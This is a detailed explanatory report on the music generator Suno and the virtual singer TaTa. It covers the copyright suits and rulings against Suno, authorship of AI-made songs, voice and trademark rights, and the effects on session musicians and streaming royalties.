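The history of these tools also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because people remember the ones that lasted. In 2021, Factory New sold digital art as NFTs, which are tradable certificates of ownership, including a picture of a "super toilet" for $6,500. The NFT market crashed the following year.

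Timbaland and Portillo predicted in June 2025 that the backlash would die down. It hadn't by August 2026, when the rapper Tyga released *$tarface*, an album made partly with AI. He called this "no different than when Auto-Tune came out", according to 103 JAMZ's *Tyga Says He Used AI To Make New Album* (2026). AsiaOne's *Tyga responds to Doja Cat's criticism of his new AI album* (2026) reports that the singer Doja Cat, who had recorded two songs with him, insulted him over the album in a livestream. The music magazine *Pitchfork* gave it zero, according to Chandler's *Tyga Gets 0 Rating From Pitchfork For AI-Boosted $tarface LP* (2026). Later that month, the singer Mary J. Blige drew criticism just for advertising Suno, according to Davis's *Mary J. Blige Faces Backlash Over A.I. Ad Campaign* (2026). Tyga and Blige are real people with long careers, so objections to an invented woman can't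 explain the hostility towards them.

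## Copyright in the training recordings, the uploads and the finished songs

A recorded song normally has two copyrights. One covers the composition (the tune and the words) and usually belongs to the songwriters and their publishers. The other covers the recording and usually belongs to a record label. Record companies say Suno trained on their recordings unlawfully, and a producer accused Timbaland of uploading his beat to Suno without permission. Under US law, parts of any song Suno generates have no copyright owner.

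### The record companies' suits

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in a federal court in Massachusetts on 24 June 2024, listing 560 recordings that they accused it of copying to train its model. That August, Suno told the court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno with a 500m valuation has admitted training its AI*. Suno announced Timbaland as its adviser two months later.

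Timbaland's records were very probably in that data. Sony and Universal, which are suing the firm he advises, own some of his best-known work. Sony owns Justin Timberlake's "Cry Me a River", and Universal owns Nelly Furtado's album *Loose*, much of which Timbaland produced.

Suno's main defence is fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. In its answer to the labels' amended complaint, Suno (2026) argued that any copying happened in "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public" and led to a new product that infringes nobody's rights. A court deciding on fair use weighs four things:

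- the purpose of the copying, and especially whether it produces something new
- the kind of work copied
- how much of it the copier took
- the effect on the market for the original

Suno's case is strongest on the purpose of the copying, because its model makes new songs instead of replaying old ones. It is weaker on the nature of the works and the amount copied, since songs are creative works and Suno copied whole recordings. The effect on the market is likely to matter most. The labels argue that large numbers of cheap generated songs reduce demand for human ones, which lawyers call market dilution, even if no generated song copies any particular record.

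In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about market dilution in cases about books, though both accepted the training before them as fair use. William Alsup, in a case against the AI company Anthropic, compared the dilution argument to complaining that schools teach children to write. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, thought that dilution could often defeat fair use, but that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of it.

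The labels are trying to supply such evidence for music. Their second complaint cites a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), a page on PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. But that figure measures supply, and songs that nobody plays don't draw listeners away from other music. TaTa's audience in March 2026 was too small to hurt a major label, so the labels' argument depends on the combined effect of many AI songs.

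The labels don't currently claim that Suno's finished songs infringe their rights. US law lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording, as long as they don't copy the actual recorded sounds. A cover band that reproduces a record note for note needs permission from the songwriter, but not from the label. So even if the labels win their claims over training, "Glitch x Pulse" would not automatically infringe.

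#### The YouTube downloads

Universal and Sony have also accused Suno of breaking through YouTube's protection against downloading, a "rolling cipher" that the labels say hides the address of the media file. In May 2025 Suno told them that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free tools such as YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*.

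The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. Suno argues that the cipher doesn't control access, because anyone can watch a YouTube video. The labels answer that viewers have access only to the stream, not the file. On 18 August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV let the labels add the claim, but he said he could not decide it without evidence about how the cipher and the tools work. The labels could win on this claim even if the training was fair use.

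In a separate order that day, Saylor refused to let them add 61,026 recordings to the case. He wanted to settle the fair use question without delay and pointed out that they could file another suit. They did so on 18 September, listing 60,202 recordings they had identified after gaining access to Suno's training data.

The amount at stake depends far more on the second suit than on the first. US law lets a court award a fixed sum for each infringed work, without proof of the actual loss:

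| Award for each recording | First suit (560 recordings) | Second suit (60,202 recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $84 million | $9.03 billion |
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $420,000 | $45.2 million |
| $200, the minimum for innocent infringement | $112,000 | $12 million |

Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026, so the highest award would exceed the company's value, while the lowest would barely affect it. Suno has pleaded innocent infringement in case it loses on fair use. It also accuses the labels of copyright misuse, or using their copyrights to extend an unlawful monopoly. It repeated that defence in the second case, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

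Neither suit is close to a result. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. The same day, Saylor gave both sides until 22 June 2027 to file motions for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. He is therefore unlikely to rule on fair use before the second half of 2027.

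### The Warner settlement

Warner left the case on 25 November 2025, when it settled with Suno and became its partner. The deal came days after Suno raised $250 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno*. Warner had settled with Suno's competitor Udio the week before, and Universal had settled with Udio in October.

Shulman promised new models built with licensed music in *A new chapter in music creation*. He said Warner's artists could choose to let users make new songs with the artists' names, likenesses, voices and compositions, and would earn money from it. Suno also agreed to let only paying users download songs, with a monthly limit for each subscription. Its professional program, Suno Studio, kept unlimited downloads. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised Suno, reported that Suno acquired the concert-listing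 service Songkick as part of the deal. The companies have not published the financial terms.

Shulman's announcement gives artists a choice about the use of their voices and identities but doesn't mention one about training on their recordings. Labels usually own those recordings, so Warner could license many of them without asking the performer. The lawyer Naraghi had predicted this problem when the talks began, and warned that artists might get nothing if their contracts didn't cover such income (*Timbaland Suno Highlight the Legal Risks of AI Music Tools*, 2025). In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over the AI settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

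Suno released its licensed model, v6, in September 2026. Suno's product chief told Axios that the company had trained v6 on Warner's music and users' data, and had kept some "technical and preference learnings" from earlier models. Universal and Sony call this a roundabout way of training on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). They probably reason that users' data includes songs made with the old models. If those models learned from Universal's records, a new model trained on the songs they generated could indirectly learn some of the same things.

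TaTa's 2025 songs could be part of this data too, since Timbaland and Portillo made them on Suno.

### The hacked source code

A hacker gave outsiders their most detailed view of Suno's training data. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* describes source code from 2023 and 2024 that lists collections of audio and their lengths.

| Collection, as named in the code | Hours |
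|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 |
| youtube_music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | 62,117 |
| imslp | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | 17,615 |
| deezer | 12,287 |
| jamendo | 3,726 |
| free sound | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 |
| Total | 381,813 |

The total would take about 44 years to play. If "ytm" stands for YouTube Music, as seems likely, about 70 per cent of it came from YouTube. Another file recorded 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. The 113,879 hours divided by that number gives an average of 3.4 minutes per clip, the length of a typical pop song, so Suno probably collected whole songs.

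At that average, the whole list would hold about 6.8 million tracks. Suno has admitted in court to using tens of millions of recordings, so the list is probably incomplete. Some of the listed material may have been licensed. Jamendo and Freesound host music and sounds that their makers have released for reuse, though often with conditions, and the score library IMSLP holds much out-of-copyright material.

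Suno had already told the labels about the YouTube downloads, so the hacked code added less to their case than the headlines suggested. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* treats the code as corroboration. It was more surprising that Suno had taken audio from Deezer, which now labels AI songs.

The hacker also took customers' data. *A hacker accessed Suno source code* (Holt, 2026) quotes Suno as saying that "no sensitive personal information was compromised". That is hard to reconcile with *Suno* (2026), an entry in Have I Been Pwned's public register of data breaches. The entry lists more than 55 million email addresses and tens of thousands of purchase records, some with home addresses and partial card details. It dates the breach to 25 November 2025, the day Suno announced the Warner deal.

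### The ruling in Munich

On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ruled against Suno on training and largely upheld a claim by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). GEMA had sued in January 2025 over six songs, which *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the German music site laut.de, lists as "Atemlos", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Both sides agreed that Suno had trained on them, according to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026).

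The court found four separate infringements, which The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists as copying the songs for training in the United States, storing them in the model, offering that model to the public, and reproducing the songs in its output. On storage, Suno argued, as AI companies usually do, that a model holds statistics and not songs. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards part of the original sound but still contains the song. They reasoned that if a user can get a song back out of the model, it contains a copy.

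The court applied American law to the training because it took place in the United States. After 30 pages on fair use, it rejected the defence, partly because Suno had obtained the songs by getting around YouTube's download restrictions. Judge Saylor doesn't have to follow a German court's reading of American law. His case also differs because the labels own recordings, which Suno may legally imitate, while GEMA represents the owners of compositions and could object to output that repeated a tune or a lyric.

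The judgment was not final when issued, and the court still had to decide on any damages. The same court's November 2025 ruling for GEMA against OpenAI is under appeal. Suno retired its older models weeks after losing, so the ban's practical effect also depends on whether v6 can reproduce the six songs.

### Suits by musicians

Individual musicians have made claims that the labels have not. The country singer Tony Justice leads a proposed class action for independent artists, which includes a claim about Suno's output. The suit alleges that the software can replicate real artists' songs and vocals, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026). Judge Saylor let most of the case continue on 20 August 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*. He decided only that the claims were plausible enough to go forward.

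Jason Isbell and several other musicians filed another proposed class action against Suno in September. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports their claim that Suno extracts the attributes that make a musician recognisable. That would cover a singer's voice, which copyright doesn't protect. The publisher Round Hill had sued in August. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings v. Suno*, a lawyer's running record of the cases, lists nine music suits against the company, five of them in California.

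### Timbaland and K Fresh's beat

Timbaland got into a copyright dispute within two weeks of announcing TaTa. In June 2025 he posted a video in which he uploaded a track to Suno and played the remix it produced. The beat belonged to the producer K Fresh, who had not given permission. Another musician, Curtiss King, critiqued the clip on Instagram and then invited K Fresh to talk about it, according to RouteNote's *Timbaland AI remix apology*. NPR's critic, in the essay carried by Michigan Public, called the remix a "flagrant facsimile", and Naraghi reports that it kept K Fresh's signature tag, the short phrase a producer puts on a beat to identify it.

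Timbaland at first replied that it was only a remix and a demonstration. On 20 June, K Fresh and his lawyer, Ryan Schmidt, published a letter giving Timbaland and Suno 24 hours to meet five demands. Stereogum's *Timbaland Apologizes To Producer Amid AI Record Label Controversy* lists them as an apology, proof that Suno had removed the beat from its model and training data, a plan to prevent a repeat, a way for artists to opt out, and a promise to use only licensed music in demonstrations. K Fresh and Schmidt also pointed out that Timbaland had 30 years of his own music to choose from.

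Timbaland apologised in less than four hours. He said that an artist had sent him the song, that he had believed the artist fully owned it, and that he should have checked. He had not sold the remix, and he took the video down.

His lawyer, Tynia Coats, said in the same post that he had broken Suno's terms of service but not the law, according to AllHipHop's *Timbaland Apologies To Producer, Averting All-Out AI War*. (Stereogum credits her remarks to Timbaland.) The claim that he broke no law is doubtful. A producer who makes a beat normally owns the copyright in it, which includes the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it and play it in public, and Timbaland did all three. An honest mistake about ownership can reduce the damages, but it isn't a defence, and the lack of profit doesn't settle the matter either. He might have argued fair use, or that the artist who sent the song had a licence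 broad enough to cover a remix, but no court examined any of this.

Coats's claim that no court had required an AI company to delete what its model had learned from a removed song was better supported. The Federal Trade Commission had made companies delete models, but in privacy cases. The Munich ruling came a year later and weakens her point a little, because it is harder to argue that a model merely learned from a song if it contains a copy of it. The ruling would help K Fresh only if the model could reproduce his beat.

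The letter's claim that K Fresh's music was now permanently part of Suno's model was overstated. An upload guides the song the user is making, and it changes the model only if Suno later trains on it. Coats said the audio was no longer on the platform, but Suno didn't publicly offer the proof K Fresh had asked for.

### Suno's rules for uploads

Suno requires users to own what they upload. To enforce this, it announced in *Ensuring Content Integrity* that Audible Magic, a firm that identifies recordings by their acoustic fingerprints, would check uploads. Audible Magic's software compares each file with a database of known recordings, so it can miss an independent producer's unreleased beat, as it did K Fresh's. The labels later used Audible Magic to find their own recordings in Suno's training data.

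Suno says it may warn or temporarily suspend users who break its rules, and permanently ban those who do so repeatedly. K Fresh complained in a letter that Suno had stayed silent about what its own adviser had done.

Users also give Suno a permanent, irrevocable licence to copy and adapt their uploads without payment, according to ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* (2026), which records the contract as of September 2026. Another clause in that record allows training on uploads and makes users promise that they need nobody else's permission. If Timbaland uploaded K Fresh's beat under a similar clause, he made that promise without having asked K Fresh. PCAM, a British society of composers for film and advertising, objects in *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform* that musicians who upload their own melodies are helping to train the software for nothing.

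Timbaland keeps the copyright in a demo he uploads because Suno's licence to use it isn't exclusive. But he can't later withdraw that licence unless he has negotiated different terms as an adviser.

### US law on AI-generated work

Under its contract, Suno lets free users use their songs only for private, non-commercial purposes and assigns to paying users "all of its right, title and interest" in their output. Suno can only assign rights that exist, so a subscription doesn't give users copyright in any part of a song that copyright law doesn't protect.

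The leading American case on AI authorship is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that an author has to be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and operated the machine, but he raised this too late and the judges did not decide it. The ruling excludes TaTa and Suno as authors, but it doesn't settle what Timbaland can claim.

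The Copyright Office had dealt with that question in a report in January 2025. It concluded that a person can own what they contribute to a work made with AI, but not the parts whose expression the software determined. It looked at several kinds of contribution:

- Prompts alone don't give the user enough control, because they describe an idea and leave the software to work out the details.
- Choosing one result from several doesn't make the user its author. The Office compared it to tending a garden, in which the gardener doesn't determine how the plants grow.
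- A person's own work stays protected when they feed it into the software and it remains recognisable in the result.
- A person can own creative changes to the output, and a creative arrangement of several pieces of it.

As an example of the third kind, the Office described an artist who uploaded her own drawing and had software turn it into a realistic image. The Office registered the parts of her drawing that viewers could still see and excluded what the software added. Timbaland uses demos in a very similar way.

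The day after the report came out, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image assembled from about 35 separately generated pieces. The protection covers the selection and arrangement of the pieces, not each piece itself. The Office had refused to register a prize-winning picture that Jason Allen made with at least 624 prompts unless he gave up any claim to the generated parts, and he sued in Colorado in 2024. His argument that long and careful prompting amounts to authorship is closer to Timbaland's position than Thaler's argument was.

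Stage Zero first advertised TaTa as an "autonomous" artist. If she had been one, nobody could have owned the copyright in her songs in the United States under these rules. The 2026 description of her as "human led" supports a copyright claim much better, whether or not her makers chose it for that reason.

### Who owns the parts of a TaTa song

The table applies the Office's approach to "Glitch x Pulse", assuming Timbaland and Portillo made the song the way they described in June 2025.

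| Part | Who made it | Likely protection in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Demo | Timbaland | Full copyright in the composition and in his recording |
| Lyrics | Human songwriters | Full copyright |
| Generated arrangement | Suno, from the demo | Only what listeners can still recognise from the demo |
| Generated voice | Suno | None in the performance |
| Finished recording | Suno, with human editing | Only the editing, mixing and arrangement of the parts |

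The arrangement is the hardest part to judge. Suppose Timbaland's demo has a drum pattern and an eight-bar tune, and Suno keeps both but adds a bridge. He owns the tune and whatever is original in the drum pattern. Nobody owns the bridge, so another producer could use it without asking. Timbaland's praise for the new song structures Suno gave him was good publicity for the software, but it could complicate registering the songs with the Copyright Office, because applicants must disclose generated material unless the amount is trivial.

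Copyright in an ordinary pop recording is based on the work of the performers and the producer. If the founders' account is right, the early TaTa songs had no performer, so only the producer's work counts toward copyright. An AI-generated track would have almost no recording copyright of its own if Timbaland released it unchanged, and more if he split it into stems, edited them and mixed them again.

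In practice, this gap is smaller than it seems. Anyone who copies all of "Glitch x Pulse" also copies the lyrics and the recognisable parts of the demo, so the songwriters could sue. The gap matters when someone takes only generated sound, such as a producer who samples a few seconds of the backing track or a wordless vocal phrase. Stage Zero would have trouble objecting unless Timbaland's own music was audible in the sample.

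"Not So Bad" has a stronger claim to copyright if a person sang it, as the label says. The singer's performance would give the recording an ordinary copyright, which the label could own if she has signed it over. The same limits still apply to any parts that AI arranged.

Pacific Music Group may also have more rights at home in Hong Kong than in America. Hong Kong's copyright law protects computer-generated music for 50 years and treats whoever arranged for it to be created as the author. It also protects sound recordings without requiring a human performer. Hong Kong law could therefore protect the bridge that has no copyright owner in New York. A Beijing court reached a similar result in 2023, when it gave a man copyright in an image he had made by prompting an AI model.

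### Whether anyone can own TaTa's voice

American copyright law protects a particular recording but not the sound of the voice in it, whether a person or a program produces that voice. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York applied this rule to AI when two voice actors sued the company Lovo for cloning their voices. He dismissed their claim that new speech in the cloned voices infringed copyright, but let them pursue claims under state laws that protect a person's identity.

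Those laws give a living singer considerable protection. In 1988 Bette Midler won an appeal that let her sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her. Tennessee explicitly added voices to its law in 2024, with AI in mind. But the right belongs to the person whom listeners recognise. According to her makers, the TaTa of 2025 had no such person behind her, so someone who imitated her voice would not be taking anyone's identity.

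The same laws could also be used against Stage Zero. Suno's model was trained on millions of recordings, and a voice it generates may resemble one of the singers. If listeners mistook TaTa for a particular real singer, that singer might have a claim, and the Isbell suit could show how broadly courts will accept such claims. Nobody is known to have recognised their own voice in TaTa's.

Stage Zero's control over the generated voice therefore comes from its Suno account, not from a property right. It can keep the Persona private, but it can't stop someone who finds a similar voice by chance from using it. The company also may not be free to move the voice to another AI system. Suno's terms forbid users to train other AI systems on Suno's output, so Stage Zero would need Suno's permission to build its own TaTa model from her old songs.

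The performer of 2026 has rights in her own voice, and Suno's tool for custom voices covers only the user's own voice, according to ConductAtlas' copy of the terms. A contract with her could give the label a legal basis for stopping imitators, which it lacks for the generated voice. It would also make the label dependent on her. If she left, the label could keep using the name and the pink hair, but it could use a copy of her voice only if she had agreed to one.

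### TaTa's name and look

US copyright can protect a character with a distinctive and consistent appearance, which is how Disney protects its characters. But a human must have created that appearance. In 2023 the Copyright Office protected the text and page arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual pictures, which its author had made with an image generator.

Copyright protection for TaTa's appearance depends on how Stage Zero made her face. If an artist drew her first, or substantially repainted a generated image, that work has a copyright. If her makers only described her to an image generator, the pictures may have none. Anyone can use the idea of a young woman with pink hair. NextShark credited MoCity Jones with an early picture. If Jones is an independent artist, Stage Zero would need a written agreement to own whatever Jones drew.

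Trademark law is a safer basis for the business than copyright, because it doesn't require an author. It protects a name or logo that identifies a product's source, for as long as the owner keeps using it. The US trademark office registers a performer's name for recordings only if it appears on a series of them, so TaTa's second single helped meet that requirement. A registration would stop someone else from releasing music as TaTa Taktumi, but not from launching a similar singer under another name.

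The short form of her name, TaTa, is less secure, especially in Asia. Tata is one of India's largest business groups and guards its name carefully. Tata is also a heart-faced alien in BT21, a range of cartoon characters that the K-pop group BTS designed with Line Friends. Trademark law lets businesses share a name if customers are unlikely to confuse them, and few people would confuse a pop singer with an industrial group. They could more easily connect a virtual pop star called TaTa with BTS, which may be one reason to use her full name.

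## What AI singers change for paid musicians

A pop single and its video usually provide paid work for a producer, songwriters, a lead singer, session players, engineers, a director and dancers. TaTa's makers still used people for several of these jobs in 2025, but they say Suno supplied the lead vocal. They haven't said whether they hired any session players, the musicians who play on other people's records for a fee.

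### Who worked on TaTa's first records

| Job | Usual pay | TaTa's 2025 songs and video |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | A fee and a share of the recording's royalties | Timbaland, with Portillo |
| Songwriter | Royalties on the composition | Unnamed people wrote the lyrics |
| Lead singer | An advance and a share of the recording's royalties | Suno, by the founders' account |
| Session players and backing singers | A fee for each session | Undisclosed |
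| Engineers | A fee by the day or the song | Undisclosed |
| Video director | A fee | Mike Ho |
| Dancers | A fee by the day | The Jabbawockeez |
| Effects artists | A fee or a salary | Undisclosed, with some AI-generated images |

It is slightly uncertain whether humans write all of TaTa's lyrics. MusicRadar suggested at the launch that AI might write some of them, but the better-sourced report in Rolling Stone India mentions only human-written lyrics.

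A lead singer normally earns a share of the royalties for as long as people play the song, so a label that uses a generated voice saves those royalties as well as the session fee. The label says a person has since taken over the lead vocals on "Not So Bad".

Suno may have replaced few session players on TaTa's songs, because Timbaland programs many of his own drums and keyboards. But the company advertises its software as a substitute for session players. Suno's *Introduction to Studio* offers generated bass, percussion and melody parts that remove the need for "sample libraries or additional musicians". Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* quotes similar marketing about "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts".

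The effect on session players is easier to see in Nashville, where songwriters have long paid musicians and singers to record the demos they offer to stars. The city's country music industry grew up around such players. According to Futurism's *The San Francisco Sound*, a group known as the A Team contributed to tens of thousands of tracks. In *Suno Demos* (2026), the music writer Bob Lefsetz reports a conversation with the guitarist Kenny Greenberg, who said many people in Nashville now make their demos with Suno. At one session, the country singer Kenny Chesney played a demo and wanted the sound of one instrument copied exactly. Greenberg had to tell him Suno had made it. Greenberg still had a session to play on, but a Suno demo provides no work for the musicians who would once have recorded it.

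In RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026), a songwriter describes combining the two best Suno versions of a song into one polished track after many attempts. Not long before, this would have cost thousands of dollars and taken a couple of days with a producer, session musicians and engineers. Demo singers have as much to lose as session musicians. The songwriter admitted that the AI singer had possibly sung the song "better than I ever could", and Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools* quotes a similar opinion, that Suno's voices are "the best singers in the world combined as one singer".

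These Nashville songwriters use Suno to make demos, and people record the final versions. Timbaland makes the demo and uses Suno to generate much of the final version, so his method also puts work on the released record at risk.

A musician using AI can also avoid hiring people for nearly all the other jobs. Christopher Townsend, a rapper in Mississippi, created the gospel singer Solomon Ray within days of downloading Suno in October 2025. According to WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry*, he uses ChatGPT for the lyrics, Suno for the songs and other AI tools for the cover art and promotional videos. TaTa's video employed far more people. Townsend said he could see why artists would be afraid, since Solomon Ray never gets sick or takes leave and works faster than he does.

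AI lets some musicians do work they otherwise couldn't. Fortune (2026) describes a guitarist named Smith who uses AI to keep making music with Parkinson's disease, which affects his hands. Jonathan Wyner, who teaches music production at Berklee College of Music in Boston, told the Associated Press that AI could make some kinds of music possible for the first time. A musician who could never have afforded a band doesn't take a job from one by using Suno, so counting AI songs would overstate the number of lost sessions.

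### The claim that three months became two days

Timbaland said that AI tools had cut his production time "from three months to two days", according to NextShark. He didn't specify whether he meant calendar time, whether he was counting one song or several, or whether the two days included making the demo. Resident's *Launch of Stage Zero* changed the claim to say that Stage Zero could deliver "two days" worth of content. It also places the 2025 launch at a 2023 conference, so it doesn't help clarify what he meant.

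Calendar time can exaggerate how much work AI saves a producer. Suppose a song takes 40 hours of his work, spread over three months because he has to wait for a singer, a guitarist and a mixing engineer to be free. If he finishes a similar song with Suno in two ten-hour days, the calendar time falls by 98 per cent, but his working time falls only by half. Much of the remaining saving comes from not waiting for the singer, guitarist and engineer, who also lose their fees.

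Timbaland was also working partly from unfinished music, some of which he may have composed years before the two days began. Releasing a single takes more than finishing the audio, and TaTa's first song came out four months after her launch.

Three months seems long for one song, though not impossible, given other accounts of normal production times. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025) reports that a professional team usually takes weeks to get from first idea to release. The songwriter in RealClearBooks expected the studio work alone to take a couple of days without AI. Two days is therefore an ordinary time for recording a song, and Timbaland's figure would be remarkable only if it included writing, arranging and revising.

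Nobody appears to have published a trial that timed professional producers with and without a song generator. *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025) asked people who had tried a text-to-music tool how they might use it, but did not measure whether it saved them time. Its percentages are consistent with a group of only 17. Most participants liked the idea of using generated loops in their work, but they disagreed about how much control the tool gave them.

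Studies of other work have mostly found much smaller time savings than Timbaland's. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports an average saving of 1.9 per cent across 156 work tasks, and 11.8 per cent for problem-solving and data analysis. Less experienced workers saved more, so a producer with three decades of practice would be unlikely to save the most. But these are averages for general work, and a program that generates a full arrangement in under a minute could easily save more on that one task.

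The time AI saves also varies with the job. In a randomized experiment, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) found that product managers saved time on simpler design tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. A similar experiment in music could give producers comparable unfinished demos and let half the producers use Suno. Having listeners judge the results without knowing who had used it would help show whether producers who finished sooner had worked faster or just stopped earlier.

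Some musicians also doubt that the time AI removes from making a song was wasted. According to Nashville Scene's *Making Room for Home Studios*, a Nashville musician named Eastwood tried AI in a session and disliked it because getting stuck and working through the problem often takes a song somewhere unexpected.

### How streaming services divide the money

Spotify and most of its competitors don't pay a fixed price per play. They set aside a share of their revenue from subscriptions and advertisements, roughly two thirds in Spotify's case, and divide it mainly according to plays. If the pool for recordings is *P*, a song has *s* plays and all eligible songs together have *S*, the song's owner receives:

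*P* × *s* ÷ *S*

The money goes to whoever owns the recording, often a label, which then pays the performer under their contract. The composition earns a separate royalty.

Suppose a streaming service has $4 million to divide among a billion eligible plays in a month, which works out to $0.004 per play, Kapwing's average for Spotify. A singer who owns her recordings and has 10,000 plays receives $40. If AI songs add 30 million plays but no new subscribers join, the pool stays the same and each play is worth about $0.00388. The singer then receives $38.83 for the same 10,000 plays, $1.17 less than before, and all the human musicians together lose about $116,500.

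Her percentage loss equals the AI songs' share of all plays:

| AI songs' share of all plays | Payment for 10,000 plays | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40.00 | None |
| 1% | $39.60 | $0.40 |
| 3% | $38.80 | $1.20 |
| 10% | $36.00 | $4.00 |
| 25% | $30.00 | $10.00 |

If people played AI songs instead of human ones, total plays and the rate per play would stay the same, but human musicians would get fewer plays. As a group, they would lose the AI songs' share of the royalty pool, though the loss would fall mostly on those whose listeners had switched. If AI songs brought in new subscribers, the pool would grow, which could offset some of the loss.

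Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only for songs with at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. At $0.004 a play, a song just below the minimum would have earned about $4 in a year. The rule costs each small musician little, and it keeps the many generated songs that hardly anyone plays from taking money out of the royalty pool. "Glitch x Pulse" passed the minimum easily, but it earned far too little to noticeably reduce any other musician's royalties.

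In February 2026, artists' representatives launched a campaign called "Say No to Suno", complaining that AI "slop" dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists, Music Business Worldwide reported. They are right about the dilution, but the size of the loss depends on how often AI songs are played rather than how many are uploaded.

### Uploads, listening and fraud on Deezer

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on this difference. By October 2026, it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, more than half of all new songs on the busiest days (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). That was up from about 50,000 a day in November 2025 and 75,000 in April 2026 (*Dream machine*, 2026), but these songs still accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of plays.

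Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of plays of fully AI-generated songs in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Artist coalition urges music community to reject Suno AI platform*. In this kind of fraud, someone uploads songs and has automated accounts play them to collect royalties. An AI music generator makes this easier because the person can spread the plays over thousands of songs so that no single one attracts attention. Spotify has warned that harmful AI content is often meant "to divert royalties to bad actors", according to Beck's *The music industry is getting used to AI*.

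Most streaming fraud, however, involves music not made by AI. If AI songs had 3 per cent of Deezer's plays and 85 per cent of those were fake, then fake plays of AI songs made up 2.55 per cent of all plays. Fraud across the catalogue came to 8 per cent of all plays, so even on these high estimates AI songs accounted for about a third of it.

Deezer doesn't pay for plays that it identifies as fraudulent, which greatly reduces the dilution. On the same estimates, only 0.45 of every 100 plays would be real plays of AI songs, compared with about 91.5 real plays of other music. AI songs would then take about 0.5 per cent of the money, and the singer in the example would lose about 20 cents instead of $1.20. A service that detected less of the fraud would pay for more fraudulent plays, so the singer would lose more.

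In July 2026, Deezer also began deleting AI songs linked to fake plays and AI songs that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Deleting the unplayed songs frees space but doesn't save musicians any money, because songs without plays earn nothing.

Real listeners hear some AI-generated music. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent had at least one fully AI-generated song in their playlists. One song in a large collection was enough to count, so this doesn't contradict the small share of plays that such music receives.

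### What is known about musicians' incomes

Recent surveys have more often measured musicians' use of AI than its effect on their incomes. In October 2025 Ditto Music, which distributes songs for independent artists, reported that 48 per cent of artists used AI to make music, a smaller share than in its 2023 research. The figure is self-reported, and some artists may not want to admit using AI. It also combines very different uses, since a singer who cleans up a recording with AI and a person who generates a whole song could both answer yes.

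In late 2024, CISAC (the international confederation of authors' societies) and the consultancy PMP Strategy made the best-known forecast of AI's effect on musicians' income. They estimated that AI would put nearly a quarter of music creators' revenue, as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028. Two years later, AI songs had a small share of plays on Deezer, so a loss that large from streaming alone looks unlikely by 2028. But musicians also earn money from background music for videos and games, where a buyer may care less who made it. Fifteen of the about 17 participants in *AI-Assisted Music Production* thought AI music was suitable for that purpose.

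Evidence from online freelancers is more direct, though it comes from other professions. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reviews studies of freelance markets after the arrival of generative AI. One found that image generators significantly reduced employment and earnings among artistic freelancers, including highly rated ones. Another found that demand fell for jobs AI could do instead, such as translation, and most sharply for short-term jobs. In jobs where AI helped the worker, demand rose for skilled people but fell for beginners. Session playing is short-term work, so demand for it could fall too, while demand for experienced producers such as Timbaland could rise.

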